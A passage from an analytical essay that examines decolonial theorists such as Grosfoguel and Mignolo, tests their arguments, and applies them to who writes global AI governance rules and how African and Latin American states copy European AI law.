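Grosfoguel asks how the world economy would look to an Indigenous woman in the Americas, such as Rigoberta Menchú of Guatemala, instead of a European man, though he doesn't claim to speak for her. An economist sees European traders looking for a shorter route to the East and, later, a system for making profits. From the woman's position, he argues, the Europeans also brought a church, armies, new languages, and rules about marriage and sex. He lists fifteen hierarchies that the colonisers set up together. Some concern class, race, gender and state power. Others place Christianity above other religions, European languages and art above others, and cities above the countryside. Another, the epistemic hierarchy, puts Western knowledge first in universities around the world.

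Grosfoguel insists that these hierarchies are inseparable because race reshapes all the others. He writes that all women ranked below all men in patriarchies before European expansion, whereas colonial rule placed some European women above some non-European men. He is right about colonial rule but wrong about the earlier patriarchies. In most older societies, including Europe's, a noblewoman outranked a male serf or slave, so race was not the first ranking to cut across sex.

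If capitalism is only one hierarchy among many, abolishing it leaves the others in place, and Grosfoguel criticises the twentieth-century left for preserving white dominance in its own organisations and governments. One country cannot escape alone either, since "a global problem cannot have a national solution". A theory this broad is hard to test. Grosfoguel is sure he has missed some hierarchies, and if each one shapes all the others, almost any inequality will fit the theory. Quijano's claim about which groups did which work is narrower, and historians can check it.

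Grosfoguel also separates a person's social location, their place in these hierarchies, from their epistemic location, the side from which they think. The two often differ, and he argues that the system succeeds by making oppressed people think like those who dominate them. He therefore rejects "epistemic populism", the view that any knowledge from below is automatically critical of those above. This means he does not have to claim that all poor people agree with him. But if the test of which side someone thinks from is whether they criticise Western dominance, "thinking from below" means little more than agreeing with decolonial theory, and disagreement from colonised people could never count against the theory.

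### Descartes and the view from nowhere

Grosfoguel (2013) writes in *The Structure of Knowledge in Westernized Universities* that the canon in the social sciences and humanities comes from a few men in Italy, France, England, Germany and the United States. Students elsewhere learn theories based on the experience of those five countries and apply them to places with a different history. He traces the canon's authority to René Descartes, who in 1637 made "I think, therefore I am" the new foundation of knowledge.

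Two of Descartes' ideas separate knowledge from the knower's place and society. The first is dualism, the doctrine that the mind is a different substance from the body. A mind that does not depend on a body has no particular place in the world, so place cannot influence what it knows. The second is a method that Grosfoguel calls solipsism, in which the thinker reaches certainty by questioning himself alone, so his relations with other people cannot influence his knowledge either. Without these two ideas, knowledge comes from someone who has a body and lives in a society. The Colombian philosopher Santiago Castro-Gómez calls the position Descartes claimed the "point zero", a point of view that its holder does not acknowledge as one.

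Grosfoguel draws on the philosopher Enrique Dussel to explain why anyone in seventeenth-century Europe would have claimed such a position. Dussel argues that "I conquer, therefore I am" came before Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Europeans had been conquering other peoples since 1492, and only someone who already felt himself to be at the centre of the world could take his own mind for the mind in general. Grosfoguel concedes that the second claim does not follow from the first, and adds extermination as the link between them. He counts four campaigns between 1450 and 1650 that destroyed knowledge along with people. The victims were Muslims and Jews in Spain, Indigenous peoples in the Americas and then Asia, enslaved Africans, and women burned as witches in Europe.

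This destruction may explain why European learning had fewer rivals afterwards, but not why Europeans thought their learning was valid everywhere, which the link was supposed to explain. Grosfoguel's portrait of Descartes is also doubtful. He writes that Descartes' "I" replaced God as the foundation of knowledge, but in the *Meditations* Descartes relies on a God who does not deceive to be sure of almost everything beyond his own existence. He adds that no earlier tradition claimed god-like knowledge, though Plato wrote about grasping eternal truths some two thousand years before Descartes.

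The complaint about reading lists does not depend on any of this, because anyone can count how many authors on a syllabus in Lima or Dakar come from those five countries. Schools, publishers and money could have produced the imbalance even if Descartes had no influence on it.

### Mignolo on who is speaking

Mignolo pays more attention to such institutions. *Epistemic Disobedience, Independent Thought and De-Colonial Freedom* (Mignolo, 2009) starts from the French linguist Émile Benveniste's distinction between what someone says and the act of saying it. Words like "I", "here" and "now" have no definite meaning until the listener knows who is speaking, where and when. Mignolo extends this to whole academic disciplines, arguing that every claim to knowledge has a locus of enunciation, the social and geographical position from which someone makes it.

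A sociologist can write in Bengali or Akan, but mainstream colleagues will not read the work until someone translates it into English, French or German. Mignolo argues that sociology written in English is just as local, yet passes for sociology in general. He draws on Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, who compared African science to the trade in raw materials. African scholars supply data, while laboratories in richer countries process it and decide what to study. Mignolo places these arrangements within the "colonial matrix of power", his version of Quijano's idea, which links control over the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge.

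Mignolo's remedy is epistemic disobedience, or refusing the rules that decide what counts as knowledge, not only particular conclusions. He thinks civil disobedience of the kind Gandhi and Martin Luther King practised could achieve only reforms so long as it stayed within Western ways of thinking. Epistemic disobedience begins with delinking, which means no longer treating Western categories as the required starting point of thought. People who delink may still read Kant. In another essay, Mignolo writes that Western paradigms are not alien to decolonial thinking but no longer determine what is legitimate. His model is Linda Tuhiwai Smith, a Maori scholar in New Zealand who uses the tools of anthropology to advance the Maori cause rather than the discipline itself.

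Mignolo distinguishes delinking from "de-westernization", which he associates with the Singaporean writer Kishore Mahbubani. De-westernizers want non-Western countries to set the rules of a capitalist economy. Like them, Mignolo refuses to take instruction from the West, but he objects that they keep economic growth as the goal, so defying Washington does not by itself make a government decolonial.

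Mignolo and Grosfoguel share most of their vocabulary, and Grosfoguel often cites Mignolo, but they differ over how much of Western thought to keep. Grosfoguel wants to overcome Eurocentrism "without throwing away the best of modernity". He admires the Zapatistas, an Indigenous movement in southern Mexico, for accepting democracy and redefining it as "commanding while obeying". Mignolo, writing for transversal, warns that nobody will find a way out by going back to Greece, Rome, the Renaissance or the Enlightenment.

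Grosfoguel and Mignolo also disagree about where to begin. Grosfoguel thinks global power must change before North and South can have an equal dialogue, whereas Mignolo starts by decolonising knowledge. Grosfoguel still hopes that dialogue between several traditions can produce a "truly universal" perspective, an ideal known as pluriversality. Mignolo (2015) writes that European philosophy may be global but "certainly cannot be universal".

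### Testing the shared argument

Both writers rely on an argument that one can set out in six steps:

1. All knowledge is situated. Whoever makes a claim does so from some position in the hierarchies of class, race, gender, language and geography.
2. That position affects what people ask, what they notice and what they take for granted.
3. Since Descartes, Western thinkers have presented their knowledge as independent of any position.
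4. Their claims to universality therefore hide a position.
5. Colonial power spread these claims and ranked other people's knowledge below them, and the ranking outlasted colonial rule.
6. Western claims therefore do not hold universally, and nobody has to start from them.

The first premise is hard to dispute if it means only that every thinker lives somewhere. Mignolo calls it "just the beginning" and admits that it applies equally to decolonial theory. How far the second premise holds depends on the subject. A theory of the family will probably reflect the families its author knew, but the proof that there is no largest prime number reflects hardly anything of its author's circumstances.

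The third premise is too broad. Marx and Nietzsche both attacked the idea of a neutral thinker, and Grosfoguel cites Donna Haraway, an American scholar of science, for the view that knowledge is always situated. If the premise is narrowed to many Western thinkers, the fourth step follows for them. Someone who speaks from a position while claiming to have none is hiding that position. But this is a fault in how they present their claim, which may still be true. The fifth step is a historical claim, and Quijano's account of labour and Hountondji's account of science give it reasonable support.

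The sixth step does not follow. Inferring from a claim's origin that it is false, or true only locally, is the genetic fallacy. Oral rehydration therapy, a drink of water, salts and sugar that treats diarrhoea, is a good example. In a 2005 article that Mignolo quotes, the physician Richard Cash wrote that researchers in many countries repeated studies of the treatment. Their studies added little to the international literature, but local results helped to convince their own paediatricians. The treatment worked wherever researchers tested it, but where they tested it affected whether doctors trusted it. Mignolo presents the article as a case of American experts deciding what is good for poor countries, yet Cash complains in the same passage that outsiders too often set those countries' research agenda.

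A doctrine's origin can still be a reason to suspect it. Hull's example is the doctrine that countries grow richer through free trade than through protection. In the 1870s the Argentine politicians Vicente López and Carlos Pellegrini replied that free trade suited Britain's established industry but would ruin young industries that could not yet compete. Hull finds three biases in the doctrine. Its supporters had generalised from an unrepresentative sample of rich countries; its predictions were reliable only for countries like those; and industrial countries gained when others believed it. López and Pellegrini objected to the doctrine without concluding that economics has no general truths. Their objection leads to a better general rule, under which free trade suits some industrial conditions and protection suits others, though the rule's Argentine origin does not make it any truer.

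The doctrine of racial hierarchy is different because it is false everywhere, and was never a local truth that someone overgeneralized. Anyone who denies that a claim can be true or false for everybody gives up the simplest objection to racism.

According to Hull, Quijano and the early Grosfoguel corrected mistakes in this ordinary way. Later writers, including Mignolo, concluded from the failure of certain general claims that no claim can be universally true. Hull calls this kind of leap from an empirical fact to a metaphysical conclusion "hyperphilosophism".

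Mignolo's defenders could answer that he is often making a different point, about authority. He denies that a Maori anthropologist has "epistemic privileges" over a New Zealander of British descent, but says that the latter has no right to tell Maori people what is good for them. Origin matters to this claim because the people who live with a decision have a special standing in it and usually know things that outsiders do not. The claim needs a premise about self-government that is missing from the six steps, though many Western liberals would accept it. This defence does not cover Mignolo's remark that European philosophy cannot be universal, because that remark is about what philosophy can achieve rather than who has authority.

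A sounder, more modest sixth step would be that people are entitled to ask for evidence from their own circumstances before they accept a claim, when those making it have generalised from a narrow range of countries and profit from being believed. This supports much of what Quijano, Grosfoguel and Mignolo want, but the evidence may still favour the Western view.

### Táíwò on who owns modern ideas

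The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who teaches at Cornell, objects less to the logic than to what the theory implies about Africans. His book *Against Decolonisation* (2022) calls the prevailing view of colonialism "necessarily and justifiably negative", as Hull (2023) reports in a review, *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*. But Táíwò wants to reserve the word "decolonisation" for self-government in politics and economics, according to African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?* He argues that extending it to culture and ideas fails to take African agency seriously, because people can adopt an idea from elsewhere, change it and make it their own.

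Táíwò supports this with history. In *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, an interview in Times Higher Education, he says that Christianity, not the colonialists, brought modernity to West Africa. Africans returning from abroad led the new missions of the early nineteenth century, and colonial governments later "subverted" what they had begun. On this account, West Africans who demand a fair trial or a vote are claiming something that colonial rulers withheld from them.

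Decolonial writers can accept more of this than Táíwò's title suggests. Grosfoguel writes that democracy took shape through contact between the West and other peoples, and that fundamentalists who reject it as Western have accepted a Eurocentric premise. Mignolo praises Ottobah Cugoano, a formerly enslaved African in eighteenth-century London, for turning Christianity against European Christians. But they would date colonial power much earlier. Grosfoguel's colonial system begins in 1492 and includes the slave trade, and many of the returnees were freed slaves or their descendants. The global spread of the Christian church is also one of his fifteen hierarchies.

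A lawyer in Lagos might want liberal democracy in the usual sense. Táíwò can take that choice at face value. Grosfoguel's distinction between social and epistemic location lets him treat it as a sign that the lawyer thinks from the dominant side. To do so fairly, Grosfoguel would need a way to tell conviction from submission, and he offers none. Reviewers disagree about Táíwò's book overall. Marshall (2022), in *Decolonization and its discontents*, considers the argument lively but flawed, while the Blog of the APA's *For Modernity* (2023) recommends the book very highly. On agency, though, Táíwò's argument is stronger than Grosfoguel's.

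### Rivera Cusicanqui and Lehmann on decolonial theory in Latin America

Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui, a Bolivian sociologist of Aymara descent, supports decolonisation but distrusts the professors who write about it. In *Ch'ixinakax utxiwa* (Rivera Cusicanqui, 2010), she accuses Mignolo and others at American universities of building careers on ideas that Indigenous movements and Andean intellectuals had already worked out. She argues that they restate these ideas in academic jargon and so cut them off from the struggles that produced them. She recalls being asked to cite Quijano in an English-language publication for ideas she had reached independently. She believes a theory of decolonisation is worthless unless its proponents also practise it.

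Rivera Cusicanqui also argues that the "multicultural" state recognises Indigenous people only as figures from an idealised past, which denies them a place in the present. Scholars who quote Indigenous cosmology as an alternative to modern life risk doing the same.

Grosfoguel had made almost the same complaint about other scholars. After a conference at Duke University in 1998, he criticised the Latin American Subaltern Studies Group, whose members worked mainly in the United States, for locating theory in the North and the people they studied in the South. Mignolo, who teaches at Duke, presents his own argument as coming from South America, the Caribbean and the Latino population of the United States. He can also rely on the distinction between social and epistemic location, under which a professor at a rich university can think from below.

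Rivera Cusicanqui's charge does not refute the theory, because an idea can be right even if a professor profits from it. Rejecting an idea because of its source is the genetic fallacy, here as elsewhere. But Mignolo and Grosfoguel ask everyone else who is speaking and from where, so they have to answer that question too. If she is right, the trade Hountondji described has continued, with ideas leaving the Andes as raw material and returning as theory.

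In his book *After the Decolonial* (2022), the Cambridge sociologist David Lehmann argues that decolonial theory exaggerates the differences between cultures. He summarises the argument in *Más allá de la decolonialidad* (Lehmann, 2023). Raza's review, *David Lehmann, After the Decolonial*, describes the alleged mistake as an inflated idea of cultural difference, which treats the Indigenous and the Western as closed, uniform worlds and ethnic groups as stable over time.

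There is some evidence for this in the texts. Grosfoguel contrasts the Western idea of nature with the Andean Pachamama, the Islamic *tawhid* and the Chinese Tao, as though the last three expressed a single outlook. Mignolo finds many kinds of "our modernity" around the world but only one of "theirs", shared by France, England, Germany and the United States. Both writers also provide evidence against it. Grosfoguel, for example, holds that European modernity has touched every culture, that there is no "absolute outside", and that colonised peoples' knowledge mixes the traditional and the modern. *Criticizing Decoloniality and Its Criticism*, a response to Lehmann in the same journal, goes further by discussing coloniality alongside other forms of power, including the "nationality" and "imperiality" of power. This answers Lehmann better than the disclaimers do, because it removes the need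 to trace every injustice to the divide between Europeans and everyone else.

Hull (2022), in *Epistemic ethnonationalism*, makes the harsher accusation that decoloniality theory, despite its roots on the left, has converged with the thought of the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin and shares its tendency to police identity. Mignolo would reply that the politics he has in mind is open to anyone who wants to join. The comparison fits Grosfoguel even less, because he considers nationalism complicit in Eurocentrism. He argues that nationalist governments reproduce coloniality within their own borders, so a state may free itself from Western rules and still treat its minorities as a colonial power would.

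## The decolonial argument against Northern framings of AI governance

Decolonial critics of AI governance point out that a few rich countries write most AI principles. Governments and international bodies present these principles as universal, but the critics argue that they reflect the worries of people in the countries that wrote them. So the principles leave out harms that fall mainly on the South, and the people who suffer those harms have no say in what the rules should address. The critics conclude that adding more Southern delegates to the existing bodies would not be enough, because those bodies have already decided what the problem is.

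Researchers can test the claim about authorship by counting documents, and the claim about whose worries the documents contain by reading them. The claim about standing is harder to test and depends more on the theory of coloniality.

### Coloniality applied to AI

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac brought decolonial theory to AI researchers. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Png at the University of Oxford. They use "algorithmic coloniality" to describe how algorithms continue colonial patterns of power, and they divide it into oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

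Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems keep one social group below another, as when police software trained on records of discriminatory policing repeats the pattern. Algorithmic exploitation occurs when companies take unfair advantage of already marginalised people, for example by paying them very little to label data or by testing unfinished systems on them because local law offers little protection. Algorithmic dispossession occurs when policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and deprive everyone else of them. Mohamed and colleagues include AI governance itself in this category, so in their account the rules can cause colonial harm as well as prevent it.

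One of their examples is the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows that did not reflect their priorities. Their freedom to refuse suggests that they had more power than "dispossession" implies, but refusing only kept them out of the agreement without adding their concerns to it. "Dispossession" would fit better if a trade treaty stopped a country from requiring companies to store its citizens' data at home, since the country would then lose a power it had.

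Mohamed and colleagues also write that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. Only the Nigerian election fits that sequence, because the American presidential election and the British referendum on leaving the EU both took place in 2016. They also say the firm chose countries with weaker data protection laws, a point that does not depend on the order of events. They warn against reducing everything to North against South, and several of their cases come from rich countries, including predictive policing in New Orleans and child-welfare software that New Zealand's government first aimed at Maori families.

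Other scholars apply Quijano's account of labour and knowledge to how companies produce AI. They argue that the supply chain follows colonial routes, with minerals leaving Africa and Latin America, profits going to Western companies, and poor countries bearing much of the harm from electronic waste. They also see a colonial division of labour, since most of the secure, well-paid engineering jobs are in the West while people in Kenya, India or the Philippines label images and filter violent text. They argue that AI companies present knowledge built from Western data and categories as objective, which pushes other kinds of knowledge aside.

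Good evidence supports the argument about labour. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in 2023 that junior workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour for reading descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, so that ChatGPT would not repeat such material. Low pay alone does not show coloniality, because companies look for cheap labour everywhere and many data labellers live in the United States. But colonial history helps to explain where the work goes. English is an official language in Kenya, India and the Philippines because Britain or the United States once ruled them.

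The argument about knowledge is weaker. A common example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 finding that commercial face-analysis software misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. The engineers who built the software would call that an error by their own standards, and better data can reduce it.

In *TWAILing AI Governance*, Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) make the argument in legal terms. They belong to Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school whose members hold that international law sustains global hierarchies while appearing neutral. Their main example is the bilateral investment treaty, which often lets a foreign company claim compensation from a state whose new law damages its investment. A government that wants to restrict what a company does with local data must therefore consider that it may have to pay compensation. Effoduh and Mudeyi name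 no case in which a treaty stopped an African data law, and they report that Nigeria has adopted data protection rules. They also criticise Free Basics, Facebook's offer of free access to a few websites, as a way of harvesting Africans' data. India's telecoms regulator ended the scheme in India in 2016, so states can sometimes act against such companies.

As a remedy, Effoduh and Mudeyi want international law to recognise data sovereignty, the right of a state or community to control data collected from its people or territory. They compare it to the control over natural resources that newly independent states claimed in the twentieth century. But a government would hold this right on behalf of people it may also be watching. Effoduh and Mudeyi themselves warn that AI surveillance in Africa and Asia serves domestic elites as well as foreign powers.

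### Who writes the principles

According to Anthony and colleagues, the 2020 count in which Europe and North America accounted for 58 percent of initiatives came from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. They collaborated on The Future Society's *Areas for future action in the responsible AI ecosystem* (2020). The co-chairs of the GPAI working group involved admitted that they had little time to analyse so many initiatives.

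The Igarapé Institute has a newer and larger database, with 734 policy instruments up to 2024. Of those from a single region, 64 percent came from North America or from Europe and Central Asia, and 2 percent from sub-Saharan Africa. The two catalogues used different criteria, so the higher figure does not show that the imbalance has grown. Within the Igarapé database, Southern countries' share of the instruments issued each year rose from 20 percent in 2017 to 38 percent in 2024, although they account for only about a quarter of the whole collection. The 2024 figure is based on just 77 instruments, and the institute suspects that its records for that year are incomplete.

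A count of documents also gives a company's ethics pledge the same weight as the EU's AI Act. Companies and their associations issued 13 percent of the Northern instruments and 3 percent of the Southern ones. Leaving these out would lower the North's share only from 74 to 72 percent, so corporate promises do not explain its lead. The balance between North and South looks different for binding laws, but the Igarapé Institute found only three comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025, from the EU, China and Peru.

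Treaty negotiations follow a similar pattern, with Latin America as a partial exception. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European countries, negotiated its 2024 treaty on AI with the help of eleven non-member states. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), five of the eleven were Latin American and none was African. Okolo and Raji identify the five as Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, and report that none had signed by July 2025. The claim that rich countries do most of the writing is therefore right overall, and most clearly so for Africa.

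### Whose concerns the principles reflect

*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) argues that the North and the South have different concerns about AI governance. Bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and GPAI pursue what Png calls "inclusive AI governance", inviting Southern participants to help shape guidelines for responsible AI. Scholars and activists aligned with the South ask who owns the undersea cables and data centres, who holds the patents, who mines the minerals and who labels the data. In Png's account, official discussions seldom address these questions.

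The Igarapé Institute's figures show a similar pattern. The institute linked 450 of the 734 instruments it collected to human-centred values and fairness, and only 234 to inclusive and sustainable development. But it was looking for instruments concerned with AI safety and alignment, so it was likely to find fewer about development.

Texts that Southern governments wrote themselves are a better test of whether different authors give a different account of the problem, and the African Union's 2024 AI strategy does give a different account from the EU's AI Act. Okolo and Raji describe how the strategy sorts risks into environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. Its concerns include electronic waste, data centres' demand for water and the loss of native knowledge. The AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous their use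 is.

Other texts show much less difference. The 2024 guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has seven principles similar to the OECD's. The 2023 Santiago Declaration, from Latin America and the Caribbean, adopts all ten of UNESCO's. A Nigerian bill on the use of AI even leaves out sustainability and inclusive growth, which the OECD principles include. A decolonial critic could reply that these governments have absorbed a Northern outlook. That may be true of some, but it is as hard to test as Grosfoguel's idea of epistemic location. The Santiago Declaration also has a simpler explanation. UNESCO's members include nearly every Southern state, so the declaration's supporters may have been endorsing a text they had already helped to adopt.

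National rules often omit the same subjects. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that only 29 percent had a framework for protecting workers from the effects of AI, and only 27 percent had one that dealt with its environmental effects. Most of the 135 countries are in the South, so most Southern governments must have left out two of the subjects that Png considers distinctively Southern. By contrast, 106 countries were promoting AI literacy. Teaching people about AI is uncontroversial, whereas protecting workers or limiting data centres may deter investors. This could explain the gaps in both rich and poor countries, without any difference in outlook between them.

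### How people read the same values in different places

Even if every government wrote down the same values, people might understand them differently. *Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) studied this through interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers identified 62 possible participants who knew both AI and a particular culture well, and 14 completed an interview. They represented ten countries: Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia. The researchers asked them to define five common values (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context".

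Participants often described privacy as something a family or community shares, not only as one person's control over personal data. They valued transparency because it let them question a system and decide whether to trust it. One participant described farmers who became uneasy about sharing their data when nobody could explain how an AI tool predicted rain. Participants saw fairness more as having access to AI and being represented in it than as equal results for different groups. Most also thought bias reflected whose knowledge counts, not just faults in the data.

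Such differences can affect what a law requires. Suppose a company wants DNA samples to train a medical model. A woman's sample also reveals a good deal about her brothers and cousins. If privacy belongs to individuals, she can decide alone whether to provide it, but if privacy belongs to the family, they have a say too. A law that requires only her consent applies the individual view, whether or not its drafters realized it.

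The study cannot show how common these readings are, and Oguine and colleagues do not present their findings as generalisable. Asking people to define a value from their culture's standpoint also invites them to stress how their culture differs from others. The study had only one participant from France and one from the United States, too few to form a Northern comparison group. Many Americans would also agree that a service is unfair if poor people cannot reach it. In the evidence on privacy, Oguine and colleagues attribute a remark about Maori extended families to a participant whom they list under Bangladesh.

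The most useful finding is that the participants did not reject any of the five values. This counts against the view that fairness and privacy are Northern values, but it supports the narrower complaint that one interpretation of them is often treated as the only one. Under the OECD's transparency principle, information should be "appropriate to the context", which allows several interpretations. A legislature or company narrows that range when it turns transparency into a detailed rule.

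Effoduh and Mudeyi go further, writing that the debate on AI ethics follows the North's moral anxieties about privacy and transparency and leaves out exploited workers, colonial stereotypes and the loss of control over data. Yet they also raise privacy complaints of their own, objecting that companies take Africans' data without consent and that Kenya and Nigeria give people too little protection against violations of privacy.

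People in the South have also challenged digital systems in court. Png describes how the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission argued that Kenya's national digital identity system violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. Kenya's Nubian minority has long struggled to obtain identity papers, so it understood what was at stake without a Northern guideline. Adams and colleagues, whose index comes from a research centre in South Africa, also chose human rights, along with the UNESCO Recommendation, as their standards for judging governments.

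The critics can accept all this and still argue about priorities. They might say that privacy matters but should not draw attention away from wages, mining and data ownership. That claim is more modest than calling the principles foreign, and the evidence for it is much better.

### Lack of capacity, or a difference in outlook

Poor countries may write fewer principles because they have fewer specialists and less money. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70 percent of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten. Many people from these countries who become AI researchers leave for countries with better pay and equipment.

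The Igarapé Institute found that the number of instruments a country has issued seems most closely related to its score on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. The link is partly circular, because the score includes the country's legal framework. Singapore is better evidence for the capacity explanation. It is a former colony, but it is rich and well educated, and it has 24 instruments in the database, almost as many as Australia's 26.

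One decolonial reply is that colonial rule helped cause the lack of capacity, so the explanations based on capacity and outlook can both be true. This is fair as history, but the remedies still differ. Southern governments need training, money and computing power if capacity is the obstacle, but if the obstacle is outlook, even a well-equipped ministry would still be answering questions that others had chosen.

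Another reply concerns bargaining power. Adams and colleagues found that 78 percent of responsible AI frameworks in Southern countries were non-binding, compared with 42 percent in Northern ones. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, denies that the South merely needs to catch up. He cites Peru's comprehensive AI law and Uruguay, which gave platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them. In his view, Southern governments have the skill to write binding rules but depend on foreign technology they cannot yet replace. A second foreword, by Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme, lists bargaining power as a constraint alongside infrastructure, finance and technical skill.

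Opp's view fits the evidence better, since two countries are too few to show that skill is plentiful across the South. Dhar is probably right that skill would not be enough, because a ministry with excellent lawyers may still give in if its only cloud provider threatens to leave. But this argument is about dependence, and it would hold even if Northern and Southern officials agreed completely about which harms matter. It therefore supports the complaint about unequal power but has little bearing on framing.

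Dhar also reports that the EU's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the index's first edition. Anyone who wants to set aside Northern rules has to consider what would replace them.

### China among the rule-writers

China's role makes it harder to attribute power over AI rules to a Western outlook. Effoduh and Mudeyi say officials in Beijing, Brussels and Washington drafted the OECD principles and the AI Act. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the EU, so they are wrong about those two texts, but their list reasonably describes where power lies. The Igarapé Institute counts 27 Chinese instruments, about the same number as France's. European and American actors still led most of the main initiatives in 2023, but Global Partners Digital (2023) took China's announcement of a Global AI Governance Initiative as one sign that this was beginning to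 change.

Png observes that some writers call the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of building digital infrastructure abroad, neocolonial, while others see it as a Southern alternative to Western domination. A regulator in Nairobi may face much the same problems with a Huawei cloud contract as with an Amazon one. If whoever makes the technology gets to shape the rules, technological power explains much of the pattern without reference to European ideas.

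Mohamed and colleagues call the governments and companies that impose standards "metropoles", a word for the centre of an empire, and contrast them with the periphery that has to live with those standards. Beijing can therefore be a metropole too. But these terms would describe ancient Rome just as well, and they leave out Quijano's specific claim that European conquest and the invention of race produced today's ranking of peoples. That claim may help explain the reach of EU and OECD rules, but China's influence needs a different explanation.

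### Seats and the authority to define the problem

Critics of AI governance often conflate the complaint that a country is absent when others write the rules with the complaint that it is present but cannot change what the rules are about. Png calls the second situation the "paradox of participation", a phrase from development studies for cases where structural harms persist despite inclusion. She also cites Rivera Cusicanqui's idea of *gatopardismo*, the strategy of calling for revolutionary change while altering power structures only on the surface.

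*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts only Kenya and Singapore as Southern among the eleven members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and finds that the institutions' mandates do not cover monitoring systems already in use. If Kenyan officials were most worried about software that scores borrowers today, they could attend every meeting without the network taking up their concern. Adding Southern members would not help unless they could also change the mandates. Rittel and Webber would expect this, since they argued that the way a problem is stated limits the remedies considered.

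Png proposes three roles for people and governments in the South. They should challenge institutions that exclude them, as campaigners do through lawsuits and calls to suspend facial recognition. They should be recognized as experts on what counts as harm. And they should offer other ways of governing, by sharing decisions inside existing institutions, forming coalitions such as the Group of 77 developing countries, or building and refusing technologies locally.

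Recognizing people who live with a harm as experts on it would do most to shift authority over the problem. Png argues that they understand the harm best. They usually know things that distant officials miss, such as what months of reading about torture does to a content moderator, but they may know less about causes. A borrower who is refused a loan can know that the refusal was ruinous without knowing whether bad data or a cautious bank caused it, so a good inquiry would need both the borrower and a statistician. Png's proposal allows this, provided the statistician does not decide alone what to investigate.

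It also matters who speaks for the South. In the Kenyan identity case, the government that built the system and the groups that sued over it were both Southern. Png acknowledges such conflicts between states and their citizens. Adams and colleagues found working arrangements for civil society to take part in AI governance in only 36 of the 135 countries. Giving governments more authority over the international agenda could therefore do little to improve the position of data workers and minorities.

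Oguine and colleagues also conclude that inclusion alone is not enough. They warn of "participatory extraction", in which a company or official body collects local knowledge from communities but gives them no veto over how it is used. A veto makes sense for a community deciding whether to hand over its own records, but it would work badly in a treaty negotiation, where any one government could block protections that people in other countries wanted. A less drastic option is a right to put a subject on the agenda and receive a reasoned answer, which would still have given the Kenyan officials a way to raise the scoring of borrowers.

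There is much stronger evidence that the South lacks seats than that Southern delegates who have seats cannot change the agenda. Neither Png nor Effoduh and Mudeyi follow a negotiation from first draft to final text to see which Southern proposals failed and who opposed them. The Council of Europe treaty would be a good case to study, because five Latin American governments helped negotiate it but had not signed it by July 2025. They may have lost the argument over what the treaty should cover, or they may have been slow to sign. Comparing their proposals with the final text would help show which.

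## Copying European AI law: evidence from Africa and Latin America

A government with little say over international rules can still write its own laws, but drafters in Africa and Latin America often begin with a European text. Lawyers call a law or rule copied from another country or region a legal transplant. The Scottish legal historian Alan Watson popularised the term in the 1970s and argued that borrowing was the main way law changed. Much of this borrowing came through conquest. Spain and Britain took their law to their colonies, most of which kept much of it after independence.

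### How a rule travels

European rules spread partly through the "Brussels effect", a term that Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined in 2012 for the EU's power to regulate the world through the size of its market. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to meet European standards, and it applies them everywhere if a separate version for other countries would cost more than it saved. A legal transplant occurs only if other governments then pass similar laws, and the company may lobby for them so that its local competitors bear the same costs.

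The effect may be weaker for AI than for chemicals or cars, because a developer can often adapt software for each country. If a developer sells the same hiring tool in Berlin and Nairobi, Kenyan applicants benefit from the tests the AI Act requires but gain no right to complain under the Act.

Trade terms can also lead a country to copy a foreign rule. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose data protection it considers adequate, including Argentina and Uruguay, which gives their governments a reason to keep their laws close to Europe's. The AI Act has no such arrangement. Donors and international organisations spread rules through advice, model texts and training. Finally, a legislature may compare several foreign laws and choose the one it likes best, or copy the most readily available one because it has little time.

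Any of these routes can lead to the same text. A close resemblance between two laws is good evidence of copying, but it does not show that anyone put pressure on the country that copied.

### The African Union's strategy and the charge of mimicry

Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, calls the copying "normative mimicry". He examines the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria. He argues that these policies import outside models with little adaptation to local legal traditions and ways of knowing, and so reproduce colonial hierarchies. In his view, mimicry and external dependency leave African governments with fewer choices, even when they describe their policies as digital sovereignty.

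The 55-member African Union adopted its AI strategy in July 2024. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025), an editorial in *Science and Public Policy*, provides some of the best evidence for Effoduh's charge. In the strategy's section on regulation, the Union promises to consider "emerging best practices" and lists the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a British AI regulation as examples. But Canada had not enacted its bill, and Britain had introduced no such regulation.

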